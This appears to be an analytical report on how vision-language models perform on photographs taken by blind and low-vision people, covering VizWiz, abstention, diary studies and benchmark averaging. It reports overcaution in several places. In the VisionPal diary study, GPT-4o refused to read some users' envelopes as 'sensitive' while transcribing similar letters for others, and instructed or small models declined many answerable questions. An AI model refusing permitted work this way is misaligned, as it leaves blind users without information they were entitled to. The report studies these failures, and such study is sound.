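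WildDoc shows documents, while the text in VizWiz photographs is often a few words on a curved or shiny package, where a model can use knowledge of brands to fill in missing letters. It has no similar help with a number in a table, so the same damage to an image could reduce accuracy more on documents than on products. WildDoc's questions also came from people who could see the document, so they are probably less vague than those in VizWiz.

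PureDocBench, DocPTBench and Wild-OmniDocBench measure transcription, not question answering. A transcription score is based on all the text on the page, while a user usually wants one fact. On a creased menu in PureDocBench, the specialised program MinerU2.5-Pro omitted "Hazelnut" from a list of ingredients that it had transcribed in full from the clean page. Eight missing letters hardly affect the page's score, but they could matter a great deal to someone with a nut allergy.

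## Whether models decline when a photograph cannot support an answer

The document tests and the study of product photographs used only pictures that contained the answer, so models never had to decline. Photographs taken by blind people often don't contain the answer, and crowd workers judged more than a quarter of VizWiz questions unanswerable. Most VLMs answer such questions anyway unless told not to, and small models from 2026 are little better. Models decline far more often when instructed to, but they then also refuse questions that can be answered from the photograph.

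### Why clean benchmarks rarely test this

In 2018, Gurari and colleagues compared VizWiz with 14 earlier VQA datasets and found that nearly all of the earlier ones were built on the assumption that every question had an answer. People usually wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so the picture contained the answer. Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while declining to answer scores zero.

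Some newer benchmarks add unanswerable questions to clean images. UNK-VQA changes a noun in the question or edits the picture, and MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, for instance one without the correct option, as *Dr. No* (2026) describes. But the wording can reveal which questions are unanswerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on only the questions and options of MM-UPD, and it separated solvable from unsolvable questions with 90% accuracy. A model could therefore score well on MM-UPD without judging the picture.

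Declining matters more to someone who can't check the answer. A sighted person who hears "tomato soup" while holding a can of beans will notice the mistake. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* reports how 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers from human experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. The blind and low-vision raters found all three sources about equally plausible, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters who could see the photographs gave Gemini clearly lower marks for correctness.

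Gemini's short answers rarely mentioned doubt, which was one reason blind raters trusted them. Answers from the experts and GPT-4V often included a warning that the picture was too poor to be sure, which made them less convincing. People may therefore trust an assistant that guesses over one that admits uncertainty.

### Predicting answerability in 2018

When Gurari and colleagues trained classifiers to detect unanswerable questions, the only freely available detector looked for irrelevant questions. It captioned the picture, measured how similar the caption was to the question, and treated low similarity as a sign that the question was irrelevant to the picture.

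The team scored the detectors by average precision, which works as follows:

1. Sort all the questions by how strongly the detector believes that they are unanswerable.
2. Go down the list. At each question that really is unanswerable, work out what share of the list so far is unanswerable.
3. Average those shares.

Suppose two of five questions are unanswerable. If the detector puts them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If it puts them fourth and fifth, the shares are 1/4 and 2/5, and the average precision is 0.33.

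The existing detector scored 0.306 on VizWiz, about the same as random guessing, while the classifier that used both the photograph and the question scored 0.717. Gurari and colleagues suspect that the existing detector failed because it had learned from mismatched pairs of photographs and questions, whereas VizWiz questions can also be unanswerable for other reasons, such as a finger over the lens. For example, a question about milk matches a blurred photograph of a milk carton even if nobody can read the date.

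Average precision measures only the order of the list. An application also needs a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off catches more unanswerable questions but also rejects more answerable ones.

### What six models did with 600 VizWiz questions

VLMs need no separate detector, because they can generate a reply that the picture is not good enough. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* introduced VizWiz-LF, a dataset that shows how often six models from 2023 and early 2024 did so. It has 4,200 long answers to 600 questions. Each question has one answer from each model and one from a group of 20 people experienced in describing images for blind users, who spent about four minutes on each question.

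The researchers asked each model the questions twice, once plainly and once with a detailed instruction to decline if the question was unanswerable, for example because the image was too blurred. Of the 600 questions, 230 were unanswerable according to the VizWiz crowd workers. (The rates for answerable questions follow from the other figures that the study published.)

| | Unanswerable questions declined: plain | With instruction | Answerable questions declined: plain | With instruction |
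|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 32% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |
| Human experts | 57% | | 16% | |

Without the instruction, four of the six models answered at least 84% of the unanswerable questions. The instruction raised the rates of both justified and needless refusals for every model. GPT-4V, which was already cautious, gained 6 points on unanswerable questions and lost 10 on answerable ones.

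The experts' row shows that declining every unanswerable question and none of the others is not a realistic target. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable, often ones that a minority of crowd workers had also answered. They failed to answer 61 of the other 370, sometimes because they did not know the object. A model that behaved like the experts would therefore disagree with the labels on 160 of the 600 questions.

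GPT-4V and the experts often said they could not answer but still offered a tentative guess, for example that the colours suggest a jar of pasta sauce although the label is not fully legible. Admitting they could not answer was enough to count as declining, so the table doesn't separate these replies from flat refusals, even though they may be the most useful kind.

### What a refusal costs

The instruction's value depends on how often users send photographs that cannot support an answer. The next table applies LLaVA's rates to 100 questions, first with a share of unanswerable questions close to VizWiz's and then with a much smaller share.

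| Out of 100 questions | 30 unanswerable: plain | With instruction | 5 unanswerable: plain | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | 26 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Answerable questions refused | 1 | 14 | 2 | 19 |

In the first case, the instruction prevents 18 baseless answers at the price of 13 needless refusals. In the second, it prevents 3 and causes 17. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions and a baseless answer is *k* times as bad as a needless refusal, the instruction helps when

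0.60 × *u* × *k* > 0.18 × (1 − *u*)

where 0.60 and 0.18 are the increases in LLaVA's two refusal rates. With 30% unanswerable questions, *k* only has to exceed 0.7. With 5%, it has to exceed 5.7. For a box of pills that is easily true, but for the colour of a shirt it may not be. The calculation is a little unfair to the instruction, because some of the answerable questions that LLaVA refused are ones it would have got wrong.

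The smaller share may better reflect how people use current assistants. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people using Be My AI, an assistant that describes photographs and takes follow-up questions. About 5.5% of the interactions in their diaries ended without an answer because the question was unanswerable, and in another 10.4% the user solved the problem by sending more photographs. A refusal is therefore more useful if it tells the user what to photograph next.

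Needless refusals also happen in ordinary use. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people asked an assistant 549 answerable questions. It declined 59 of them (10.8%) and answered 79 incorrectly (14.4%).

### Missing information and badly captured information

A blind person who hears only "I can't tell" doesn't know what to do next. When they want to read the date on a milk carton, they may only need to hold the phone still because the date is blurred, or they may need to turn the carton because the date is on the other side.

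In *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that current models can't make this distinction. They collected 13,413 videos of up to 15 seconds that visually impaired volunteers recorded while asking a question aloud. At least two people annotated each video, and if the answer was not visible, they wrote how to film it better, for example by moving the camera slightly left. About 90% of the videos contained the answer.

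A language model compared each reply with the annotators' answer and rated it from 0 to 5 for correctness, detail and spatial understanding. The table gives average ratings for three of the ten models.

| What the video shows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible | 3.36 | 2.78 | 2.37 |
| Too blurred | 2.90 | 2.62 | 2.50 |
| Reflections in the way | 2.83 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
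| Partly out of the frame | 2.72 | 2.47 | 2.36 |
| Too far away | 2.48 | 2.36 | 2.24 |
| Too close | 2.73 | 2.92 | 2.79 |
| Covered | 2.95 | 2.74 | 2.54 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.4 to 0.9 points lower when the answer was not visible. The other two models lost less and in some cases did better, perhaps because they were already weak on good videos. Gao and colleagues write that models tended to give plausible but wrong descriptions of reflective surfaces. They also write that distant objects led to more errors than close ones because a busy background gives models more material for a wrong guess.

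These ratings are only indirect evidence for the study's conclusion. Gao and colleagues don't report how often each model declined or whether its reasons for declining were correct. If about 10% of the 5,376 test videos lacked the answer, the six lower rows together are based on roughly 540 videos. The team also trained four open models to give filming advice along with the answer, and none averaged more than 1.9 out of 5.

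*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) is a more direct test because the model must also give a reason for its response. The model sees a photograph with a claim, such as "the room number is clearly visible", and can accept the claim, reject it or abstain. Possible reasons include something blocking the view, an object outside the frame, and poor light. Tripathi took many of the photographs in pairs that differ by one physical change, such as moving the object that blocks the view. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest main scores, 0.728 and 0.727, but these scores don't show whether either model abstains when it should, because abstaining is not the right response to any of the 300 questions used to calculate them.

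### The study behind the Science News report

In April 2026 the Danish site Science News reported that AI models often guess without telling blind users that they are guessing (Hildebrandt, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). The article is based on research by Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*), who surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and then tested 12 open models (the article says 13) on tasks suggested by the survey.

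The part of the study about guessing used 98 videos from ORBIT, a collection that blind and low-vision people filmed for object recognition. Three of the researchers wrote 882 questions, a third about an object's appearance, a third about where things were, and a third about things the video did not show. For the last third, the only correct answer was that the video did not contain enough information. Another language model graded the replies.

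| Model | Appearance | Position | Not in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4% | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9% | 58.5% | 12.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.7% | 59.4% | 9.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4% | 46.3% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 49.7% | 13.4% |

The model that did best on questions about appearance did worst on unanswerable ones. Across the seven models that accept video, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is −0.5. Seven models are too few to establish that better models decline less often, but nothing in the table suggests that scores on ordinary questions predict which models decline.

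The marking may explain some of the very low scores. The instructions for writing unanswerable questions included "Is there an X in the image?" as an example. If the video shows no X, "no" is a sensible reply, but the reference answer was that there was not enough information. The study does not report how many questions had this form.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also told the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most stayed at or below 50%. MiniCPM-V and Phi-3.5-Vision improved greatly, but then also gave that reply to questions the video did answer, as the models in VizWiz-LF had done.

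The study's results support the claim that these models nearly always answered when they should have declined. In the article, Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, goes further and says that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", but the study did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

### Models from 2026

He and Chen tested newer models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. For each question, they gave the model the photograph and the question alone, and separately asked it to say yes or no whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

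| Model | Plain question: answerable ones answered | Plain question: unanswerable ones declined | Asked to judge: answerable ones accepted | Asked to judge: unanswerable ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.4% | 22.5% | 76.8% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 22.0% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7% | 14.6% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 11.9% | 90.1% | 89.4% |

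All four models answered more than three quarters of the unanswerable questions when not prompted to consider declining. When asked whether each question was answerable, they rejected most of the unanswerable ones, so they could often detect that the information was missing. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected 62% of the answerable questions. An application that showed Haiku's answers only when the model first judged the question answerable would withhold answers to most answerable questions.

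These are small, fast versions of their model families, and He and Chen did not test the largest ones. The photographs come from sighted people. A language model wrote the questions, and a person who checked 100 of them confirmed 93. Counting questions, which are rare in VizWiz, make up 44% of the collection, and the models were especially bad at declining them. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 5 of 63 unanswerable counting questions but 10 of 21 that required reading text. It might therefore decline more often on VizWiz, where many questions are about text.

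To find out where the failure arises, He and Chen examined the internal activations of two Qwen2.5-VL models. A simple classifier could use these activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of about 91%, even when the models had received only the plain question, but this information did not affect the models' replies. He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for giving answers, though they did not test this.

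They then trained the models to decide, before writing a reply, whether to answer. The smaller model's share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% on their own test, but only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4% on two others. The training data included 1,703 unanswerable VizWiz questions, but they did not test the trained models on VizWiz.

In *Lost in Contrast*, which reports the most recent VizWiz results, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 346 answerable and 166 unanswerable questions. They found that contrastive decoding, a popular method for reducing made-up answers, can remove justified refusals. The method compares the scores a model gives possible answers for the real picture and for a noisy copy, and favours answers that depend on the real one.

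Suppose a model is instructed to answer "unknown" when it can't tell, and it scores "unknown" at 3 and "toast" at 2 for the real picture. For the noisy copy, it scores "unknown" at 5 and "toast" at 1, because noise lowers its confidence. With typical settings, the method doubles the first score and subtracts the second. "Unknown" gets 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and "toast" gets 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the model answers "toast" instead of "unknown".

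The method did even worse without an instruction to decline. The nine models declined only 3 times in 21,816 replies about photographs of food. Zhang and colleagues corrected the problem by comparing the two pictures without the instruction, then adding the instruction's effect.

The measure was decision utility, which gives the usual VizWiz credit for an answer, full credit for declining an unanswerable question and nothing for declining an answerable one. The two corrected versions beat the best existing method for each model by 7.4 and 8.4 points on average. They also beat the original method on a measure that gives no credit for declining and subtracts points for wrong answers, so the gain did not come only from credit for refusals.

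However, decision utility is still a single number, and the hypothetical models D and E would tie on it at 56%, as they did under the VizWiz formula. Distinguishing them requires separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.

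## What blind people report from using current models

The photographs in VizWiz come from an application released in 2011. Since then, phone cameras have improved, some applications help users aim the camera, and users can ask follow-up questions. Recent surveys and diary studies suggest that blind people still photograph much the same things and struggle to get them into the frame, though their questions have changed more.

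### Taking the photograph is still the hardest part

Before testing models on product photographs, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025. All of them regularly used at least one AI tool to describe pictures. About 77% used AI to identify products at least once a week, and half used remote sighted helpers for this at least weekly.

Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Most respondents (63%) needed two or three photographs, and 23% needed only one. Nearly half took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and a fifth took five to nine.

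Respondents also rated how much each flaw affects the caption and how well their tool helps them notice it, both from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent).

| Flaw | Effect on the caption | Help in noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Wrong distance | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand in the way | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Bad lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

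Blind participants rated rotation as the least harmful flaw. This was true for GPT-4.1 on the product photographs but not for Molmo. Fifteen participants were unsure about rotation, more than for any other flaw. A user who hears a wrong caption can't tell from it that the label was upside down.

Camera guidance has helped only some blind users. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a product or its barcode into view, and 27 of the 41 people who gave an opinion on this feature had negative or mixed experiences. Be My AI comments on a photograph only after the user has taken it, and 21 of the 47 people who described this feedback were negative or mixed about it, often because it named a problem without explaining how to fix it.

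The survey also asked people to rate how often they encountered five kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). The most common was an accurate caption that left out critical information, with a mean rating of 3.82. Partly correct captions followed at 3.32, inaccurate ones at 3.24, captions with extra wrong details at 3.01 and completely invented ones at 2.66.

VizWiz accuracy is poorly suited to detecting the most common error, which is leaving out details the user needs. One respondent complained that the AI would identify a product as "beans" without saying what type, but that answer gets full credit on VizWiz if three crowd workers gave it. *Cripping AI* (2026), which examines AI through disabled people's experiences, questions using sighted crowd workers' answers as the standard, because most of these workers don't know what information blind people need.

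### Two weeks with GPT-4o

The diary study in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* recorded each photograph and conversation, rather than relying on memory as surveys do. Twenty blind and low-vision people, 18 of them in the United States, took part between October and December 2024. They used VisionPal, an application the researchers built on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It describes each photograph in one sentence and then lets the user ask questions. The participants made 551 entries and asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photographs.

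| Reply to the 549 answerable questions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Wrong | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| Question ignored | 4 | 0.7% |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

In total, 122 replies (22.2%) contained something false, whereas about 92% of the opening descriptions had no errors. A model writing a one-sentence description can mention only what is easy to see, but answering a question often requires one particular detail, which may be small or blurred.

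Questions about text and graphics were the most common kind and had the worst results. Of 156 such questions, 64 got a correct or incomplete answer, 54 got an answer that was at least partly false, and the model declined to answer 28. The errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

Most refusals to read text happened because the model treated the content as sensitive, not because the image was poor. It did so inconsistently, refusing to read one participant's envelope but transcribing another's letter about salary payments. When text was unreadable, the model tended to answer anyway.

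A current application probably makes fewer errors than this, since GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. Models had already improved a lot by 2024. In the same team's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions got the top accuracy rating. The two studies defined that rating differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

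### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

The VisionPal participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76, even though more than a fifth of the replies contained something false. Low ratings typically came when a participant could check the answer. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the application answered no. A friend who was there could see the mould, and the participant gave the answer a low trust rating. A wrong dose sounds as plausible as the right one, and there may have been nobody there to correct it.

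*Say It My Way*, the ten-day diary study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, found the same pattern. A participant who heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 knew that the date was wrong. But a few participants accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily check.

More than half of the survey's respondents said they rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person, so self-reports undercount errors, and some kinds more than others. Someone who wants to know the variety of a can of beans notices at once when the caption leaves it out, but may never find out that the caption named the wrong variety. One respondent described a tool that identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is severely allergic. Missing information may rank first in the survey partly because it is the easiest error to notice.

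Self-reports are better evidence of how much time and effort these tools take and what people want from them. Benchmark scores don't show, for example, that a user needed three photographs and four minutes to get a caption, or that they wanted the name of a lipstick's colour and got everything else on the label.

The people in these studies are also not typical. Garg and colleagues recruited regular AI users, mostly through their own mailing lists and those of two national organisations, and more than 80% had a university degree. All the VisionPal participants were experienced with such applications. Neither study includes people who tried one of these applications, got bad answers and gave up. The diary results depend heavily on a few people, since one participant asked 65 questions and another asked six.

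Experienced users also choose which questions to take to an AI. In the survey, 69% relied mostly on AI to read food labels, but only 28% relied mostly on it for expiry dates. The VisionPal researchers told participants not to base critical decisions on the application alone. Diary error rates may therefore leave out some of the hardest questions, which users take to a person instead.

### A set of tests built from a survey

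Karamolegkou and colleagues based their tests on a survey. They recruited its 106 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded people who turned out to have no visual impairment. Of the respondents, 87% said they used or would use AI as a visual assistant, a figure that includes people who were only willing to try it.

Respondents rated misinformation as the most common problem, followed by language difficulties, and they also reported poor image quality. Misinformation and image quality overlap as categories, because a blurred photograph can cause a false answer and the user hears only the answer.

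Besides the video questions that the models so rarely declined, the evaluation had four tasks, though not every model took every test.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing VizWiz photographs | Three of nine models scored 20 to 26 points lower on photographs with cultural content |
| Answering VizWiz questions | Best score 75.6% in English and 44.9% in 34 other languages |
| Reading Braille from computer-made images | Only one of eight models could do it |
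| Naming objects in blind people's videos | 52% to 70% for ordinary objects, 21% to 44% for assistive ones |

The low scores on assistive objects match what Massiceti and colleagues found with CLIP. Lack of training data probably explains the Braille result, because fine-tuning on examples taught one model to read Braille, raising its score for matching short runs of letters from 8.5 to 86.4 out of 100.

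Another problem is that VizWiz is an old public test, and the two best models in English, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V 2.6, had its questions in their training data. When the researchers translated 500 questions into other languages, PaliGemma fell from first to last among the nine models, scoring 16.9%. The rank correlation between the English and translated scores is about 0.13, but it rises to about 0.79 without those two models.

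Part of PaliGemma's drop is unrelated to vision, because the model often replied in English instead of the language of the question. Still, the reversal suggests that a high VizWiz score can come partly from training on VizWiz. This problem is likely to grow as more developers train on the dataset.

### Whether VizWiz is out of date

The photographs in VizWiz probably still resemble what blind people photograph today more closely than its questions resemble what they ask. With each participant weighted equally, 66% of the VisionPal entries came from living spaces. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), a study of models for people with low vision, reports that the VizWiz questions Brady and colleagues studied also came mostly from homes, shops and indoor navigation. Food packages and other household products are common in both.

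The next table compares the kinds of questions in three applications. The VizWiz column comes from a random sample of 1,000 questions that Brady and colleagues classified. The categories don't match exactly, and the Be My AI figures count whole conversations instead of single questions.

| What the user wanted | VizWiz, 2011–12 | VisionPal, 2024 | Be My AI diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| To identify something | 41% | 22% | 9% |
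| A description | 24% | 27% | 40% |
| Text read out | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| To find where something is | no such category | 4% | 10% |
| To confirm something | no such category | 19% | no such category |

Users ask fewer identification questions when the application describes more of the image before they ask anything. VizWiz gave no opening description, VisionPal gave one sentence, and Be My AI gives a long description. Identifying things was still the most common goal that VisionPal participants gave for their entries, but the opening description often does this before they have to ask "What is this?" A benchmark with as many identification questions as VizWiz therefore tests something like the opening description, and has fewer of the specific follow-up questions on which GPT-4o made most of its errors.

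VizWiz also pairs each question with a single photograph, while Be My AI users often got their answer by sending another. The benchmark can therefore measure how often one photograph fails, but not how often users who can send more end up without an answer.

The share of unanswerable questions is even harder to compare. The VisionPal researchers judged 77 of 626 questions (12%) unanswerable, compared with 28.63% in VizWiz. But in an earlier classification of 495 VizWiz questions, which *Say It My Way* uses for comparison, only 7% were classified as unanswerable. Much of the difference between old and new figures may therefore come from who decides what counts as unanswerable.

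Privacy rules also make VizWiz differ from everyday use. About 17% of the VisionPal entries contained sensitive content such as medical or financial information. Gurari and colleagues removed photographs with such content from VizWiz before they published it.

A single photograph can't capture some current uses. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), eight blind or visually impaired people walked through indoor and outdoor scenarios and asked ChatGPT for help over live video. *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark of videos that blind people recorded, tests unprompted reminders and step-by-step guidance that the model must adapt as the user moves, neither of which is in VizWiz. According to *PAVE* (2026), even the newer datasets mainly reward factual agreement and do little to account for differences in how blind people want to receive information.

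Neither diary study appears to report how many of its photographs were blurred, badly framed or rotated, so there is no direct evidence that flaws are as common now as they were in VizWiz. The survey suggests that framing is still a problem, and a better camera doesn't help when a label faces away from the lens. The public dataset from *Say It My Way* has 408 interactions, including the photographs participants agreed to share. Crowd workers could label these photographs using the list of flaws that Chiu and colleagues used for VizWiz, which would allow a first comparison, though the photographs come from only 11 people.

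## How average scores hide losses, and how a test suite can show them

Developers and buyers often compare VLMs by a single average over many benchmarks. This average can rise even as a model gets worse on photographs taken by blind people, because gains on clean images outweigh the loss. Published results contain a few such cases, but not enough to show that they are common. Test suites can reveal these losses with modest effort, mainly by reporting scores separately.

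### How nine gains cover one loss

Suppose a suite has ten equally weighted benchmarks, nine with clean images and one with photographs taken by blind people. A new version of a model gains 3 points on each of the nine and loses 9 on the tenth. The average rises by (27 − 9) / 10 = 1.8 points, so the new version looks better.

A model that loses *L* points on one of *n* equally weighted benchmarks still raises its average if it gains more than *L*/(*n* − 1) points on each of the others.

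| Benchmarks in the suite | Gain on each other benchmark that cancels a 9-point loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points |
| 22 | 0.43 points |
| 50 | 0.18 points |

Adding benchmarks to a suite therefore makes a loss on any one of them easier to miss.

A real upgrade followed almost the same pattern, though the loss was not on VizWiz. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and its successor, LLaVA-1.6, including results on ten question-answering tests, not counting two near-duplicates. The newer model scored higher on nine of the ten, including VizWiz, where the score rose from 54.4% to 60.6%. Its average across the ten rose by 7.7 points, but its score on OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge, fell from 53.4% to 44.3%. About 60% of the total gain came from scanned documents.

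### Two models that change places

The product photographs that Garg and colleagues tested show how an average can also pick the wrong model. Molmo led Llama by 0.7 points on clear photographs and trailed it by 8.0 on flawed ones. If *f* is the share of flawed photographs in a test, Molmo's lead is

0.7 × (1 − *f*) − 8.0 × *f*

which reaches zero when *f* is about 8%.

| Share of flawed photographs | Molmo 72B | Llama 3.2 90B | Leader |
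|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.8% | 86.1% | Molmo, by 0.7 |
| 5% | 84.3% | 84.0% | Molmo, by 0.3 |
| 8% | 82.8% | 82.8% | level |
| 23% | 75.1% | 76.4% | Llama, by 1.3 |
| 50% | 61.5% | 65.1% | Llama, by 3.6 |

The 23% row matches the share of flawed photographs in the VizWiz set that Garg and colleagues sampled from, where 5,432 of 23,431 met their criteria. The true share is higher because those criteria leave out milder flaws.

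Molmo's lead on clear photographs is five out of 729, which may be chance. The difference depends only on photographs that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 75 of these, chance would typically produce a difference of about √75, or 9 photographs. Llama leads by 90 on flawed photographs, where chance would typically produce a difference of only about 30 even if the two models had never both been right about the same photograph. So the safest reading is that the models are level on clear photographs and Llama is better on flawed ones, a difference that a clean-image test can't detect.

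Adding VizWiz to a suite of clean benchmarks may not correct this. Crowd workers labelled roughly half of VizWiz photographs as flawed, so in a suite of ten equally weighted benchmarks, flawed photographs would account for about 5% of the average score. If the two models' scores elsewhere resembled those on clear product photographs, Molmo would still have a slightly higher average.

### Where current suites include VizWiz

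VizWiz is only one of the 21 datasets in *VHELM*, which ranks models by mean win rate (the average chance of beating another model on a dataset). Trailing a rival by 1 point lowers a model's win rate as much as trailing it by 20. If an update made a model fall behind 7 more of its 21 rivals on VizWiz, its win rate on that dataset would drop by 0.33, but its mean win rate would drop by only about 0.016 if all 21 datasets count equally.

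VHELM also has a separate category for robustness, but it covers typing errors, sketches, unusual images and misleading questions, not blur or bad framing. A model could therefore rank first for robustness without being tested on blurred photographs in that category.

LMMs-Eval, a toolkit that runs many benchmarks with one command, has a smaller set called LMMs-Eval Lite that gives developers quick feedback during training. The first version of Lite has 15 datasets and leaves out VizWiz. A larger version has 22 datasets and includes 500 of the 4,319 VizWiz validation questions. The first version's summary score is a plain average of the dataset scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In the larger version, the same method would give VizWiz about 4.5% of the weight.

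The method for shortening each dataset is designed to keep its average score close to that of the full dataset. That does not guarantee that the 500 VizWiz questions include enough dark or obstructed photographs to score separately.

The full toolkits include VizWiz, but users choose whether to run it. LMMs-Eval's *Current Tasks* lists it among more than 198 tests. VLMEvalKit has supported VizWiz since November 2024 and WildDoc since May 2025, according to OpenCompass' *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*. By default, VLMEvalKit gives every model the same prompt, and it does not aim to reproduce the exact scores in the original papers. VizWiz scores from different toolkits may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model, especially if only one toolkit's prompt mentions the answer "unanswerable".

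The best count of what developers report about their own models dates from 2024, when VHELM checked which kinds of test had already appeared in a benchmark paper, technical report or launch post for each of its 22 models. Only four models had results for robustness of any kind. A similar count of 2026 launch reports would show whether developers now publish more robustness results.

### Documented cases

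VHELM's scores include several pairs in which the model with the higher average did worse on VizWiz.

| Model | Mean win rate | VQA 2.0 | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.470 | 75.0% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.447 | 67.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.679 | 73.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.654 | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 0.648 | 76.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 0.557 | 81.9% | 70.7% |

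The Claude pair is the clearest case. Opus, the larger and more expensive model, scored nearly 8 points higher than Haiku on VQA 2.0 but more than 6 points lower on VizWiz. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on the VizWiz difference is about 2 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. In the other two pairs, the cheaper model also did at least as well on VQA 2.0, so its answers may have matched the short reference answers more often.

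VHELM gives each model a single VizWiz score, so these cases don't show that Opus was worse at reading blurred photographs. Haiku may have gained its points by answering "unanswerable" more often. A version of PaliGemma, which had trained on VizWiz questions, got the highest VizWiz score in VHELM, 82.5%, but its mean win rate was only 0.199.

VHELM's scores also allow a rough estimate of how similarly models rank on VizWiz and on VQA 2.0, a clean-image test. Across 18 of the 22 models, the rank correlation is about 0.55, or about 0.45 without the two versions of PaliGemma. Three of the four models excluded from both figures scored close to zero on VQA 2.0, probably because they ignored the requested answer format. With so few models, several of them versions of one another, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.8.

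But the rankings from two clean-image tests, VQA 2.0 and the multiple-choice SEED-Bench, agreed even less. Their rank correlation is about −0.07 for the same 18 models and 0.19 without PaliGemma. VizWiz and VQA 2.0 both expect short typed answers, which probably makes their rankings more similar. So a change in a model's rank on VizWiz is not, by itself, evidence that image quality caused the change.

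In both LMMs-Eval and VHELM, newer versions that clearly improved on average also held steady or improved on VizWiz. The Claude and Molmo results show that hidden losses on blind people's photographs are possible, but these sources give no reason to think that such losses usually accompany an upgrade. Smaller or compressed versions of a model are also worth checking for such losses, because developers often judge them by whether the average stays about the same.

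### Reporting each change and each flaw

The simplest remedy is to report the change on every benchmark next to the average and flag the large drops. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the sampling error on the difference between two scores is about 2.2 points when scores are near 50%. A suite of 50 such benchmarks that flagged every drop of more than 4.4 points would raise about one false alarm per update. Flagging only drops of more than 6.6 points would raise one about every 15 updates, and would still catch a 9-point drop.

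A separate score for each flaw would show which kind of photograph caused a drop in score. VizWiz photographs are already labeled for these flaws, so the main difficulty is sample size. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, only about 36 would have something blocking the view. If a model answered correctly for 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 14 points in either direction. With the 500 questions in LMMs-Eval Lite, the margin would be about 20 points.

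A test suite needs about 300 photographs with each flaw to measure each group's score to within 5 points. Its builders could deliberately select photographs with each flaw, then weight the groups by how common each flaw is when calculating an overall score.

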